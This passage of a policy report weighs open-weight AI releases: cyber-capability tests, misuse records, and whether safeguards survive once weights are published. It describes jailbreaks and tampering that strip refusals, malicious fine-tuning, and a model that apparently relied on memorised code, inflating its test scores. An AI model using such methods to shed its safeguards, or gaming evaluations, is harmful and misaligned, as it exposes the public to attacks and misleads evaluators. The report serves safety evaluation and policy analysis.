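or about a tenth as much. If it finds no replacement, however, the shortfall reaches 72 a month after two years. Weights turn a sudden loss into a slow one, which gives a government time to find another supplier but does not guarantee that there is one.

Thorbecke makes the same point about China's draft in her column. Start-ups and research institutions around the world rely on cheap Chinese models, and she thinks they could suffer even more than the Chinese industry if Beijing stopped the releases. A government can reduce this danger by keeping its software compatible with several models, so it can switch from Qwen to Llama or Mistral without rewriting everything. Maintaining that compatibility costs money even in years when nothing goes wrong, and an official who doesn't fund it is unlikely to be blamed.

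Users also remain politically dependent on the developer after a download. Chinese developers train their models to avoid subjects such as the Tiananmen Square massacre, and a school that adopts such a model adopts these omissions too. Users can correct them because the developer no longer controls the downloaded model. In February 2025 the American search company Perplexity fine-tuned DeepSeek-R1 to answer questions on about 300 censored topics and published the result, using much the same method as the one for removing safeguards. But users can correct only the biases they know about, and few schools will look for them.

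The other is physical. Kimi K3 needs dozens of accelerators, and most countries buy theirs from American companies. A government that runs Chinese weights on Nvidia chips therefore needs China's permission to get its next model and America's permission to equip its next data centre. Depending on two countries that seldom agree is probably safer than depending on either alone.

### What only a state can do, and where its reach stops

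A state's intelligence agencies may learn that a foreign laboratory is training a model for military use, or that an extortion gang has begun to use a particular open model, well before any company could. They can also test a model's knowledge of dangerous pathogens against secret information that private testers are not allowed to see. But they have trouble using what they know, since publishing the evidence can reveal how they got it. For example, China could easily dismiss Kratsios's accusation against Moonshot.

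A state can also investigate and prosecute criminals. Police with a warrant can demand an inference provider's records or seize a suspect's computer, and a court can send the suspect to prison, whereas Anthropic can at most close a criminal's account. Legislators can also ban the tools themselves. In 2025 British ministers proposed making it an offence to possess or distribute AI tools designed to generate child sexual abuse images, which would let police act against the maker of a modified model before tracing each image to its creator.

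Investigators still have to find the offender. If that person ran the model on their own computer, no provider has a record of it, and police have to start from the victim, a payment or a message. If the suspect is in a country that will not extradite them, the investigation may go no further.

Border controls work far better on chips than on weights. At four bits per parameter, Kimi K3 takes up about 1.4 terabytes, which fits on a portable drive and can be sent across a border in just over three hours on a one-gigabit internet connection. Moonshot recommends running it on 64 accelerators, which would typically fill eight large servers, and only a few companies can make these chips. Customs officers can stop a shipment of servers, and the Commerce Department can bar Nvidia from selling the chips abroad.

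US chip controls have helped to keep Anthropic and OpenAI ahead so far, although Chinese companies are finding ways around them, according to *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026), a Reuters report carried by AsiaOne. The controls slow the training of new models but do much less to limit the use of existing ones, because using a model for a few tasks takes a small fraction of the computing needed to train it.

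The American government has tried to treat published software as an export before. In 1991, when the United States controlled strong encryption as a munition, the programmer Phil Zimmermann released PGP, a free program for encrypting email, and copies soon spread abroad. Prosecutors investigated him for about three years and dropped the case in 1996 without charging him. By then, people all over the world were using PGP. A law can deter future publishers, but only those it applies to.

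The next developer to release an open-weight model is often in another country. The US government can require Meta to test a model before release, and it can limit Moonshot's access to chips and discourage its American customers, but only the Chinese government can order Moonshot to delay a release. Since October, China has had a registration system through which it would learn when to do so. The officials who run that system are responsible for China's security. If Moonshot's next model turned out to help attackers break into hospitals in Ohio, neither the hospitals nor the US government would have had a say in its release.

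## How much an open release adds to the danger of misuse

Anthropic, the signatories of the July letter and the two governments disagree partly about the factual question of how much additional harm releasing a model's weights causes. In the earlier calculations, H stood for this harm and had an assumed value. In practice someone has to estimate it separately for each kind of misuse, because a model may help hackers a great deal while barely helping scammers.

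### How to estimate marginal risk

Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues proposed a method for estimating how much an open release adds to the danger of misuse in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024). An analyst picks a specific threat, such as a gang that holds hospital networks to ransom, and estimates how much harm it already does given existing defences. The analyst then estimates how much more harm the gang could do with the model's weights, and subtracts whatever defenders gain from the same release. Kapoor and colleagues checked earlier studies of misuse against this method and found that most were too incomplete to show what open models added.

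Suppose gangs attack hospitals 1,000 times a year, 2% of the attacks succeed, and each success costs $1 million. The yearly harm is $20 million. A newly released model then makes attacks easier, so gangs make 1,500 attempts. If only the gangs use the model, 3% of the attempts succeed and the harm rises to $45 million, so the release adds $25 million. But hospitals can also use the model to close weak points. If that brings the success rate down to 1.8%, gangs succeed 27 times and the release adds only $7 million. If it brings the rate down to 1.2%, gangs succeed 18 times and the yearly harm is $2 million lower than before the release.

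The result also depends on what the gang would have used instead. A gang that can trick a closed model into helping gains less from an open one than a gang that has only a search engine. Zhang warns that estimates of marginal risk can mislead because analysts often struggle to agree on which alternative to use as the baseline.

Since 2024, researchers have measured open models' capabilities much more carefully, especially in hacking, but they still know little about how many criminals use these models.

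### What open models can do in a cyberattack

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) measures how far open models lag behind closed ones by the time between an open model's release and the earlier release of a closed model with similar scores. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026, estimated the lag in hacking at four to seven months. That lag was six to ten months in AISI's internal tests of models released between January and September 2025.

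AISI gave each model five attempts at each of 70 short tasks, which ranged from ones suited to someone like a data analyst with no security training to ones that needed an expert with ten years' experience. GLM-5.2, which Z.AI released in June, did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, two closed models released four months earlier. DeepSeek V4-Pro matched Claude Opus 4.5, which was released five months before it.

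AISI also ran each model ten times on The Last Ones, a simulated company network of about 20 machines. The attacker starts with access to the network and has to complete 32 steps in order, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got about as far as Opus 4.5, released almost seven months earlier, and stalled around step 11. AISI gives this result less weight than those from the short tasks because it has only a few such networks. It also cannot tell whether a model stalls because it lacks hacking skill or loses track of a long plan.

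Kimi K3 soon did better, reaching step 17 on average and completing the whole attack once in ten attempts, according to *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). The best American models averaged 28.5 steps. The testers also used ExploitBench, a set of 41 real flaws in the software that runs JavaScript in Google's Chrome browser, each of which a model has to turn into a working attack. K3 scored 32% and GLM-5.2 scored 24%. K3 never ran code of its own choosing on the target, the most serious outcome, while the best closed models did so on 20 of the 41 flaws on average.

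The testers had switched off the closed models' safeguards to measure their full ability. A criminal who pays for one of these models gets it with the safeguards on, whereas K3 attempted every attack despite its safeguards. The gap between what the public can do with K3 and with the best closed model is therefore smaller than the gap in their scores, and K3 may be more useful for some attacks.

GLM-5.3 was stronger still. The security company Irregular gave it 13 attack scenarios based on real incidents. The model refused none and completed three at least once, the best result Irregular had recorded for an open model (Pogorelec, 2026, *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers*). Japan's AI Safety Institute found that GLM-5.3's ability to develop attack code was more than double that of the previous model (日本時事新聞, 2026, *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価*).

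Irregular also found that some scores may overstate a model's ability to discover flaws. It had planted flaws in open-source programs and asked GLM-5.3 to find them. In about 80% of the successful runs it examined, the model had drawn on code memorized from training. Having memorized the original program can help a model spot what the tester changed, but it would not help a real attacker find an unknown flaw, because that flaw would be in the original too. Irregular has seen closed models do the same, so the problem affects comparisons between open and closed models less than it affects claims about what any one model can discover.

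Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro in October and published its weights in November. The company said it had cut hacking data before publishing the weights, according to *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026). The model was still good at hacking. In December, AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reported that it did about as well as Anthropic's closed model from June on three new simulated networks with better defences than The Last Ones. One of these networks had antivirus software running on every machine and weaker login methods turned off, according to *Open-Weight Kimi K3.1 Pro Matches Claude Mythos 5 in UK Cyber Tests* (Faisal, 2026). K3.1 Pro refused nothing, and a successful attack cost about $42. Neither model got through AISI's hardest network.

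The table compares AISI's estimates with two others. One is from Barry's Epoch AI analysis, *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*. The other is from *Offensive Cybersecurity AI Time Horizons*, which measures models by how long their tasks take human experts.

| Open model | Closed models it matched | Lag | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5 | The closed frontier on tasks timed with human experts | 5.7 months | *Offensive Cybersecurity AI Time Horizons* |
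| DeepSeek V4-Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 on short tasks | 5 months | AISI |
| GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.6 on short tasks, Opus 4.5 in a simulated network | 4 to 7 months | AISI |
| GLM-5.3 | The closed frontier on Epoch AI's combined cyber index | 6 to 7 months | Barry |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Claude Mythos 5 in three simulated networks | About 5 months, counted to the publication of the weights | AISI |

The lag has stayed at around half a year while the models have become much more capable. In June, the best open model got only a third of the way through a network with no active defences. By November, anyone could download an open model that sometimes broke into networks with antivirus software on every machine.

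AISI regards the months before open models match a closed model's ability as time to prepare, because until then an attacker can get that ability only through a service whose owner can watch for abuse. A bank that installs security updates within days can use that time, but a hospital whose scanner gets one update a year probably cannot.

How far open-weight models lag behind closed ones in hacking does not show how far they lag in other areas. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) reports that on 3 December K3.1 Pro was only 93 days behind the best closed models on general tests.

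Price matters too, since an attacker can repeat a cheap attack on many targets. On short tasks that both models solved every time, AISI found that Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 per task and DeepSeek V4-Pro cost $0.28. At those prices, an attacker could use V4-Pro on more than 40 targets for the cost of using Opus 4.5 on one.

### What a determined attacker could turn a model into

Most of these tests use a model as its developer released it. But an attacker who has the weights can train the model further, so a developer that wants to know the worst case has to try this itself first, as OpenAI did before it published gpt-oss in August 2025.

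In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) used reinforcement learning to make gpt-oss as dangerous as they could, a method they call malicious fine-tuning. For biology, they gave it a web browser and trained it on tasks related to creating a threat. For hacking, they trained it to write and run code that solved capture-the-flag challenges, puzzles in which the solver breaks into a system to find a hidden piece of text. They then compared the results with those of closed models and other open ones.

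Even after this training, gpt-oss did worse than OpenAI's closed model o3, which was itself below the "High" level in OpenAI's safety framework. Compared with other open models, gpt-oss might slightly increase what people could do in biology, but it did not advance the frontier much. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that on most of the biology tests, another open model already scored at or near the same level. These results contributed to OpenAI's decision to release gpt-oss.

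OpenAI was judging its own product, but few attackers could have retrained it more effectively, because OpenAI used its own training tools, which are among the best in the industry. That makes the first comparison fairly convincing for 2025. The second is weaker because it depends on which models other developers had already released. If DeepSeek and Moonshot had withheld theirs, releasing gpt-oss would have added more to the danger of misuse.

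The biology tests may also have been too easy to separate the models. On a test of practical laboratory knowledge and troubleshooting, gpt-oss scored 1.2 percentage points below OpenAI's closed model, and the best models were within five points of human experts' estimated score, as Zhang notes. When most models score almost as well as experts, it is hard to tell from the test which would be more useful to someone trying to make a pathogen.

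Newer open models have had less thorough public testing in biology. The non-profit SaferAI found that GLM-5.2 was only a few months behind GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 on biological and hacking tasks, and that it refused none of them, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 blocked fewer sensitive biology questions than the American models it was compared with. Both tested the model as released, so the results show that it will discuss dangerous biology, but not how much the danger could grow with further training.

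A high score on a written test also does not mean that a model can get a beginner through the laboratory work. In a trial published in February 2026, the research group Active Site randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to work either with AI models or with the internet alone on tasks that resemble the steps of producing a virus. Over eight weeks, 5.2% of those with AI completed the core tasks, compared with 6.6% of those without. The AI group did somewhat better on most individual tasks, so the trial does not rule out a modest benefit.

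Measuring marginal risk requires this kind of with-and-without comparison, but this one used models from mid-2025. In February 2026, Anthropic said it could not confidently rule out that Claude Opus 4.6 would help a moderately resourced state program develop weapons of mass destruction. Four months later, GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6 on AISI's short hacking tasks. That result does not show that GLM-5.2 also matched Opus 4.6 in biology, and AISI warns against such inferences.

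### What people have done with open models

The clearest record of misuse concerns sexual images. In *Deepfakes on Demand* (2025), Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt counted nearly 35,000 downloadable model variants, each made to produce images of an identifiable person. People had downloaded them almost 15 million times since late 2022, and 96% of the variants depicted women. Making one required as few as 20 photographs and about 15 minutes on a good home computer.

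Many of these variants were explicitly for making intimate images, and few of the people depicted could have agreed to them. The number of downloads doesn't show how many images people made, and not all of those images are sexual. The count also leaves out variants that people never posted.

The Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that finds and removes images of child sexual abuse, counted 20,254 AI-generated images on a single dark web forum in one month of 2023. Its analysts examined 11,108 of them and judged almost 3,000 to be illegal under British law. The charity also found 13 AI-generated abuse videos in 2024 and 3,440 in 2025. These figures are a minimum for the problem as a whole, because they include only what analysts found. They also cover material made with any model, so they don't measure how much open weights contributed.

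People have also used closed image models to do this kind of harm. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated that Grok, the hosted assistant on the social network X, made about 3 million sexualised images in eleven days around the start of 2026, including about 23,000 that appeared to show children. The group extrapolated from a sample, and its definition of "sexualised" includes people in swimwear. Even so, a careless host can cause as much harm in two weeks as many users of open models do in a year. X's owner restricted the feature after a public outcry.

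Documented criminal uses of open language models are fewer and smaller. In July 2025 Ukraine's computer emergency team described malicious software that used an open Qwen model to generate commands to run on victims' computers. The team attributed the software, with moderate confidence, to a hacking group that Western governments link to Russian military intelligence. The software accessed the model through Hugging Face's hosted service, so a host could have seen the requests even though the model was open. The same year the security company Cato Networks examined two hacking assistants that criminals were selling under the name WormGPT. One ran on the open model Mixtral and the other on Grok.

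A case that seemed more alarming involved a research prototype, not a criminal's tool. In August 2025 the security company ESET announced the first ransomware to use AI, a program that ran the smaller gpt-oss model. Researchers at New York University then explained that they had built it.

The larger recorded attacks used closed models. In late 2025 Anthropic disclosed that a group it linked to the Chinese state had used Claude to attack about 30 organisations, with the model doing 80% to 90% of the work. Booz Allen's *The Offensive Frontier* (2026) lists this campaign, the July intrusion at Hugging Face and a mid-August report that suspected Chinese attackers had used autonomous AI against several government bodies in an Asian country.

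### Why the same evidence persuades both sides

Attackers may prefer closed models, since those are better, but investigators would see much the same record if attackers used open and closed models equally. Suppose each kind helps in 100 break-ins a year. The company that hosts a closed model can read the attackers' requests, so suppose it traces and reports 50 of those break-ins. When attackers run an open model on their own machines, investigators have only what the attackers left behind. If investigators can identify the model in 2% of cases, they will record two on average, with a 13% chance of recording none. Finding no cases involving open models is therefore weak evidence that they are safe. It is not evidence of hidden misuse either, because investigators would also find no cases if there were no misuse.

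Supporters of open models point out that in the Claude campaign, safeguards and monitoring did not stop a serious attack, and that a state with access to Claude gains less from an open model. Supporters of closed models reply that the public knows about the campaign only because Anthropic was monitoring Claude's use, and that Anthropic could close the accounts. Both arguments are right. The first lowers the estimate of how much an open release helps a well-resourced attacker, but the second gives reason to expect attackers to switch to unmonitored models once those are good enough.

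The release of GLM-5.3 tested this expectation. In *GLM-5.3 and the Spread of Advanced Cyber Capabilities*, published in September, Anthropic researchers Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) compared the model with Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic had given Mythos Preview only to selected defenders in April because it could build complete exploits on its own, and the team found that GLM-5.3 could too. Simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's refusals in 64% to 100% of their simulated tests but failed against Claude models with safeguards. The researchers concluded that the release significantly increased what malicious people could do, though they acknowledged that defenders would also benefit.

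More than a month after Z.AI published the weights, Lambert, who has built open models, saw little public evidence that much had changed, and argued that the world would have been more or less fine even if Mythos Preview had leaked in April. After a run of serious software flaws known as Black October and a suspected theft of billions of dollars from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance, Lambert (2026), in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, largely stood by the argument but admitted to being nervous about it. By "fine", Lambert now meant an expensive period of repairs for the software industry, but not the failure of public infrastructure.

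October's events don't show how much an open release adds to the danger of misuse. Disclosures would surge whether defenders were reporting flaws or attackers were exploiting them, and Lambert gives no evidence that an open model played a part in the theft. But a month was a short time for harm to become visible, because criminals need time to build a new tool into their work and victims often take months to notice a break-in.

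Saxe, in *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency*, argues that the effect might be gradual but still large. Criminal hacking is divided among specialists, such as people who sell access to networks and people who move the money. No single task holds most of them back, so a model that is slightly better at one task changes little. An assistant that helps with every stage, and that no company can monitor, could change a great deal. This is a forecast, and it would be better supported if investigators began to find small gangs running operations that used to need large ones.

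### Whether attackers or defenders gain more

A model that finds software flaws is useful to whoever runs it. Z.AI reported that GLM-5.3 had found 2,436 flaws, including 1,097 of medium or high severity and some about 40 years old, in 269 software projects, according to SC Media's *Chinese AI model GLM-5.3 shows advanced bug-finding capabilities* (2026). If the maintainers fix the flaws, everyone who uses the software is safer.

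The with-and-without comparison applies to defenders too. Defenders used Mythos Preview to find more than 10,000 flaws in critical software after Anthropic gave them access without publishing the model's weights. An open release should get credit only for defensive work that would not have been possible with restricted access, such as Hugging Face's urgent work in July. Nobody has measured what share of defensive work this is.

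Finding a flaw also doesn't protect users until they install the fix. Lee (2026), in *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap*, tested what attackers could do before then. The developers of the Firefox browser publish the code of a security fix before the update reaches users, so anyone can study the fix and work out what was wrong. GLM-5.3 turned such fixes into working exploits for six Firefox releases at a cost of about $1,000 each. One exploit let a website copy files from the computer of anyone who visited it. As Lambert points out, an attacker would still have to get people to visit the site. But the attacker could use the defenders' own fix to find the flaw, and only a faster update could have prevented that.

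Zhang describes a further disadvantage for defenders, who have to cover every weakness while an attacker needs only one. A simple model shows how much this matters. Let d be the share of flaws that defenders fix before attackers can use them, and suppose an attacker finds k flaws independently. The chance that at least one still works is

1 − dᵏ.

If an attacker finds ten flaws and defenders fix 90% of flaws in time, the chance that at least one of the ten is still open is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%. If defenders fix 99%, it falls to about 10%. Strong models can therefore help defenders more than attackers, but only where defenders fix almost every flaw quickly. The makers of a major browser may manage this, but many hospitals and water companies run old software that they seldom update. A release could make them less safe while making browsers safer.

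Real attacks usually require exploiting several flaws in a row, which helps defenders, and the simulated networks make attacks look more likely to succeed because no human defender responds. Zhang cites an early poll in which experts leaned towards the view that attackers have the advantage in the short term. The best evidence would be a comparison of actual losses before and after an open release, but no one has made one yet.

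### How the answer differs by kind of misuse

Another open model probably adds very little to the danger of fraudulent emails and similar scams. Older open models that run on a laptop already write fluent messages in many languages. Closed models do too, because a request for a polite letter from a bank looks harmless.

Open weights have already added a great deal of harm through sexual images. Anyone can retrain an open image model and use it privately, which is why there are thousands of variants that depict particular people. The next open image model will add less harm, because people who want such pictures already have tools that work. Open video models are at an earlier stage, and the release of a much better one could add far more.

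The next open release could matter most for hacking. A model weaker than K3.1 Pro gives attackers almost nothing new, whatever its licence or country of origin, but a clearly better one would give every attacker an ability previously available only through monitored services. The test results leave little doubt about this. The number of additional break-ins is much less certain and depends on how fast the owners of old systems can update them.

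There is no public record of an open model helping anyone make a biological weapon, and the best trial found no clear benefit to beginners. But one success could be catastrophic. No existing test can show whether a release raises the yearly chance of an attack that kills a million people by one in 100,000 or by one in 1,000. The smaller increase would mean 10 expected deaths a year, fewer than many ordinary products cause, and the larger would mean 1,000.

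## Whether a developer's safeguards can survive release

A developer could lower these risks before publishing a model if its safeguards kept working on copies it no longer controls, but most safeguards do not. Researchers have made progress on longer-lasting safeguards, mainly by keeping dangerous knowledge out of a model from the start. However, these methods are much better suited to preventing biological misuse than hacking, and developers have little commercial reason to adopt them.

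### What travels with the weights

A company that hosts its own model trains it to refuse harmful requests and also uses account checks, monitoring, bans and separate filters on requests and answers. If a criminal gets the model to answer a harmful request, the filter may still block the answer, and the company may ban the account soon afterwards.

Someone who downloads a model's weights gets only the safeguards trained into them. A developer can publish a filter alongside the weights, which Tse and colleagues consider useful because it helps to prevent accidents, deters unskilled users and gives businesses something to build on. But whoever runs the model can switch the filter off. A user with a local copy can also leave out watermarks, the hidden signals that a host can add to every output to identify text or images as made by AI.

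Trained refusals are also easy to remove. *TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) tested nine kinds of tampering on 21 open-weight models, including five that other researchers had specially hardened. It scored answers to harmful requests from 0 to 1 according to how willing, specific and convincing they were. For every model, at least one kind of tampering raised this score above 0.74 while the model kept at least 90% of its score on a test of general ability. Businesses can also weaken refusals by accident when they fine-tune a model on harmless data.

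Many users lack the skill or the incentive to remove safeguards, as the *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes. That helps less than it might seem to, because one person can do the work and post the result. Suppose 1,000 people would like to publish an unrestricted version of a model, and each has a 1 in 200 chance of managing it. The chance that at least one succeeds is

1 − 0.995¹⁰⁰⁰,

or more than 99%. A safeguard that cut each person's chance to 1 in 10,000 would bring the total down to about 10%. So a safeguard can be imperfect and still be worth having, but it has to defeat nearly everyone who might try.

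### Leaving dangerous material out of the training data

Refusal training changes how a model uses its knowledge but doesn't remove that knowledge. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a developer could prevent a model from acquiring that knowledge.

The researchers trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters, on 550 billion tokens of text. They trained one model on unfiltered text. For the others, a program searched each document for specialist biological terms and set aside those with two or more. In the strictest version, the researchers discarded all of these, which removed 8% to 9% of documents. In a milder version, a small classifier checked the documents set aside from the last stage of training and returned the ones that looked harmless.

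The team used fairly harmless biology questions as a stand-in for knowledge of biological weapons. On the harder form of the test, the filtered models did no better than chance, and they lost no ability in unrelated subjects. The team then tried to teach the filtered models the missing material with 10,000 steps of further training on about 300 million tokens of specialist text. These models resisted more than ten times as much of this training as models that the team had protected only after their initial training. Fine-tuning on unrelated text, which quickly undid the later protections, did not give the filtered models the missing knowledge either.

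The attack was still small, taking about 17 hours on two processors, or roughly $100 at an assumed $3 an hour each. O'Brien and colleagues expect an attacker to have more trouble finding suitable text than paying for computing. Their text came from a project that cost over $200,000, and a collection of truly dangerous instructions would require rarer expertise. How much a model would learn from a smaller or worse collection is unknown.

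Filtering a model's training data fails when someone supplies the missing knowledge at the time of use. Researchers wrote 1,000 questions that a non-expert could answer easily after reading a scientific abstract. The filtered models answered well when they received the abstract with the question. A technique called circuit breaking, which disrupts the model's internal processing of dangerous text, largely prevented this. But no combination of defences they tested stopped an attacker who both retrained the model and gave it the abstract.

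O'Brien and colleagues point out that a person who can find the right passage could read it without a model's help. This is a good argument for a single fact, but a weaker one for a model that can search hundreds of papers, notice which ones matter and fit them into a plan. Their models were too limited to test this. A model's lack of dangerous knowledge offers less protection as the model gets better at using what it reads.

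Filtering seems to work for technical knowledge that a model can learn only from specialist documents. It works much less well for tendencies such as rudeness or willingness to help with a crime, which require no special knowledge. Casper and colleagues report that OpenAI's filtering was ineffective when applied to gpt-oss. They cannot say why it did worse than the filtering in *Deep Ignorance*, because developers seldom publish how much data they removed or how much computing they used to remove it.

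Filtering out individual words and phrases instead of whole documents can preserve more of the useful material. Rathi and Radford (2026) tested this in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* by trying to make models ignorant of medicine, again a harmless substitute for a dangerous subject, while preserving their knowledge of biology. For the same loss of medical ability, their method damaged biology less than removing documents did. Their largest model, with 1.8 billion parameters, predicted medical text only as well as a model trained on unfiltered data with one seven-thousandth of the computation. Removing whole documents reduced performance only to the level of a model trained with about one-thirtieth of the computation.

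Rathi and Radford found that models trained on filtered data learned to refuse medical questions better than an unfiltered model did, even though they knew less about medicine.

### Training a model to resist tampering

Other researchers leave the data alone and try to make a finished model forget, using "unlearning" methods that spare the developer from training it again. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), an international statement by AI safety researchers, the best of these methods withstand only several hundred steps of hostile fine-tuning when outsiders test them. Their inventors have often reported thousands or tens of thousands. The inventors may have tried weaker attacks. No standard test existed, which is partly why Hossain and colleagues built their benchmark. Tse and colleagues add that unlearning tends to hide knowledge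 rather than erase it.

Resistance lasts longer if the developer builds it in from the start. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) filtered medical documents out of the training data. After every 50 ordinary training steps, they used some of the removed documents in one step that made the model worse at predicting medical text. They then measured how much medical text an attacker would need to make each model match an unfiltered one.

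| Protection, in models of about 1 billion parameters | Medical text needed to undo it |
|---|---|
| Removing medical documents | 0.10 million tokens |
| The same, followed by unlearning | 0.15 million tokens |
| Removing medical words and phrases | 0.23 million tokens |
| Removing documents and training against medical text | 2.09 million tokens |

The combined method required 20 times as much text as filtering documents alone, compared with three times in their smallest models. It had little effect on the model's general ability but somewhat reduced its ability in biology. Even so, 2.09 million tokens is about as much text as 20 long books, and 0.01% of the model's training text. The table also shows that filtering words and phrases roughly doubled the attacker's work in this test, so Rathi and Radford's seven‑thousandfold handicap does not make a model thousands of times harder to retrain.

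These figures look far worse than those in *Deep Ignorance*, where filtered models withstood 300 million tokens, probably partly because the two teams measured different things. O'Brien and colleagues tested models on specialist questions, whereas Glarou and Jaggi counted the tokens needed before a model could predict the wording of medical articles as well as an unfiltered one. A model may pick up the vocabulary of a subject long before it learns the facts. In a longer attack, the model trained against medical text still did worse on medical questions than the filtered one. A developer could therefore advertise very different levels of protection for the same model, depending on the test.

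### Keeping risky knowledge in a removable part

Filtering also takes useful knowledge away from vaccine researchers and security teams. A developer could train one model with the knowledge and another without it, but would have to pay for two training runs. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) describes a cheaper approach, developed by AE Studio and Anthropic.

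The GRAM method adds a small module to each layer of the model for every risky subject. When the model trains on virology papers, the virology module always learns from them, while the shared part of the model learns from only some. Much of the specialist knowledge therefore collects in the module. The developer can keep the module for approved laboratories and delete it from the published version.

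The team tested this on a model with 800 million parameters and modules for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and a rare programming language. Deleting a module removed the subject about as effectively as filtering it out of the training data, with almost no loss of general ability. Because each of the four modules can be on or off, one training run produced 16 versions of the model. GRAM also coped better than filtering with mistakes in sorting the data. When the researchers labelled only half of the text, the filtered models learned the excluded subjects as well as an ordinary model would after 85% of its training, compared with 60% for GRAM. The 60% figure overstates how much GRAM learned about those subjects, because much of the skill of predicting a virology paper, for example, is knowing English.

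The attacks in this study were mild. Roland and colleagues retrained their main models on about half a million tokens per subject, roughly 1/600 of the amount used in *Deep Ignorance*, and they expect a better-equipped attacker to recover part of the knowledge. As with filtering, someone could presumably also supply a model with the missing documents. The separation became clearer as the models got larger, up to 5 billion parameters, but nobody has shown that it survives the later training that turns a model into an assistant. Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* describes the results as preliminary. The company has not used GRAM in any production model and is not sure it will.

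Some harmful knowledge may be impossible to separate from useful knowledge. A model that understands how memory works in a computer program can write the program, repair it or attack it. Casper and colleagues regard it as an open question whether filtering training data can limit hacking without harming defence. The one prominent attempt is discouraging, since Moonshot said it had cut hacking data but Kimi K3.1 Pro remained good at hacking.

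### Why developers invest little in safeguards that last

Computing is not the main obstacle. In *Deep Ignorance*, filtering took less than 1% of the computing used for training, and the share should be smaller for larger models. The cost of filtering depends on how much text there is, while the cost of training also grows with the number of parameters in use. For a model that uses 41 billion parameters at a time, the same filter would take about

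0.83% × 6.9 / 41 = 0.14%.

The larger drawback of filtering is that the model loses some abilities. A university that studies viruses would notice the gap, and a security team might choose a rival's model. Removing text may also do more harm as developers run short of it. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (2026) reports that, with enough computing power, models trained on a full pool of web text did better than those trained on text that had passed ordinary quality filters. The study did not examine safety filters, which remove different material, but it gives reason to doubt that discarding 8% of documents would remain harmless in a leading model. A developer may also not discover until the end of training that its filter failed, and would then have to start again.

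A lasting safeguard mostly benefits people who neither develop nor use the model. A hospital that uses a model to summarise notes, for example, gains almost nothing if the model can't provide information about pathogens. A developer therefore has as little reason to pay for such a safeguard as a start-up has to check its customers for misuse.

Even a customer or government willing to pay for a durable safeguard would struggle to tell whether it had got one. Outsiders can attack a model and report that they failed, but a better attack might have worked. They usually cannot inspect the training data, and a developer has a legitimate reason not to show them everything, as when O'Brien and colleagues withheld the documents they had filtered out. A superficial safeguard can therefore earn its developer as much credit as a durable one.

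The work on filtering, tamper resistance and modules described here came mostly from universities, non-profits, the UK AI Security Institute, AE Studio and Anthropic, not from the companies that publish the strongest open models. GRAM might give those companies somewhat more incentive to adopt safeguards, because they could publish the reduced version and charge approved customers for the full one, and so give up less revenue by being careful. But a security team that needed the full version would again depend on a supplier's permission, as Hugging Face did in July.

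### What open developers test and publish

Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI carried out the most thorough test that an open developer has published, the malicious fine-tuning of gpt-oss. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel note in *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* that OpenAI had delayed the release for more safety testing, and that DeepSeek and Alibaba published models of similar ability within weeks without presenting comparable evaluations. DeepSeek has since reported tests of a model without its hosted service's filters.

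Practice elsewhere was uneven in 2025. That July, Özcan and colleagues found that Meta had released its latest Llama models without publishing an assessment against its own safety framework. Mistral had published a system for moderating inputs but no further tests of dangerous abilities. Meta has since reported that Muse Spark Open met the company's release thresholds. This is an improvement, but readers still have to trust Meta's account of its own test.

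Thinking Machines Lab, a newer entrant, commits itself in *A Safe Path to Open Weights* to safety testing and staged releases, and says it is researching whether developers can separate dangerous abilities from general intelligence. It published its first open model, Inkling, in July 2026 and held back a smaller version until testing was complete. But Willison (2026), in *Inkling*, found that the model's documentation was much shorter than is usual for an American laboratory and contained almost nothing of interest about the training data. An outsider could not tell from it whether the company had filtered out anything dangerous.

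Z.AI has gone furthest in saying what open developers should do. The framework its staff wrote with Concordia AI, a Chinese safety organisation, calls for simulated tampering and for audits with full access to the weights. Under it, developers would treat an open model as dangerous at a lower level of ability than a closed one, and would suspend a release that crossed a red line. These standards are demanding but voluntary, and they appeared three months after Z.AI published GLM-5.3. The next GLM release will better show whether the company follows them.

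### How far a duty to make safeguards last could go

Casper and colleagues think that fine-tuning on enough data can undo the safeguards of any model. A law that required permanent safeguards would therefore amount to a ban on publishing capable models. A more realistic requirement would specify an attack that the safeguards must withstand, including how much text and computing power the attacker has, whether the attacker can give the model documents, and how testers measure what the model has relearned. Independent testers would have to run the attack, because inventors have often overestimated their own defences.

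What such a duty could achieve today depends on the kind of misuse.

| Misuse | What developers can build into the weights | What a duty could require now |
|---|---|---|
| Biological weapons | Ignorance of specialist knowledge, which has survived substantial retraining in small models | Filtering, and outside tests against a specified attack |
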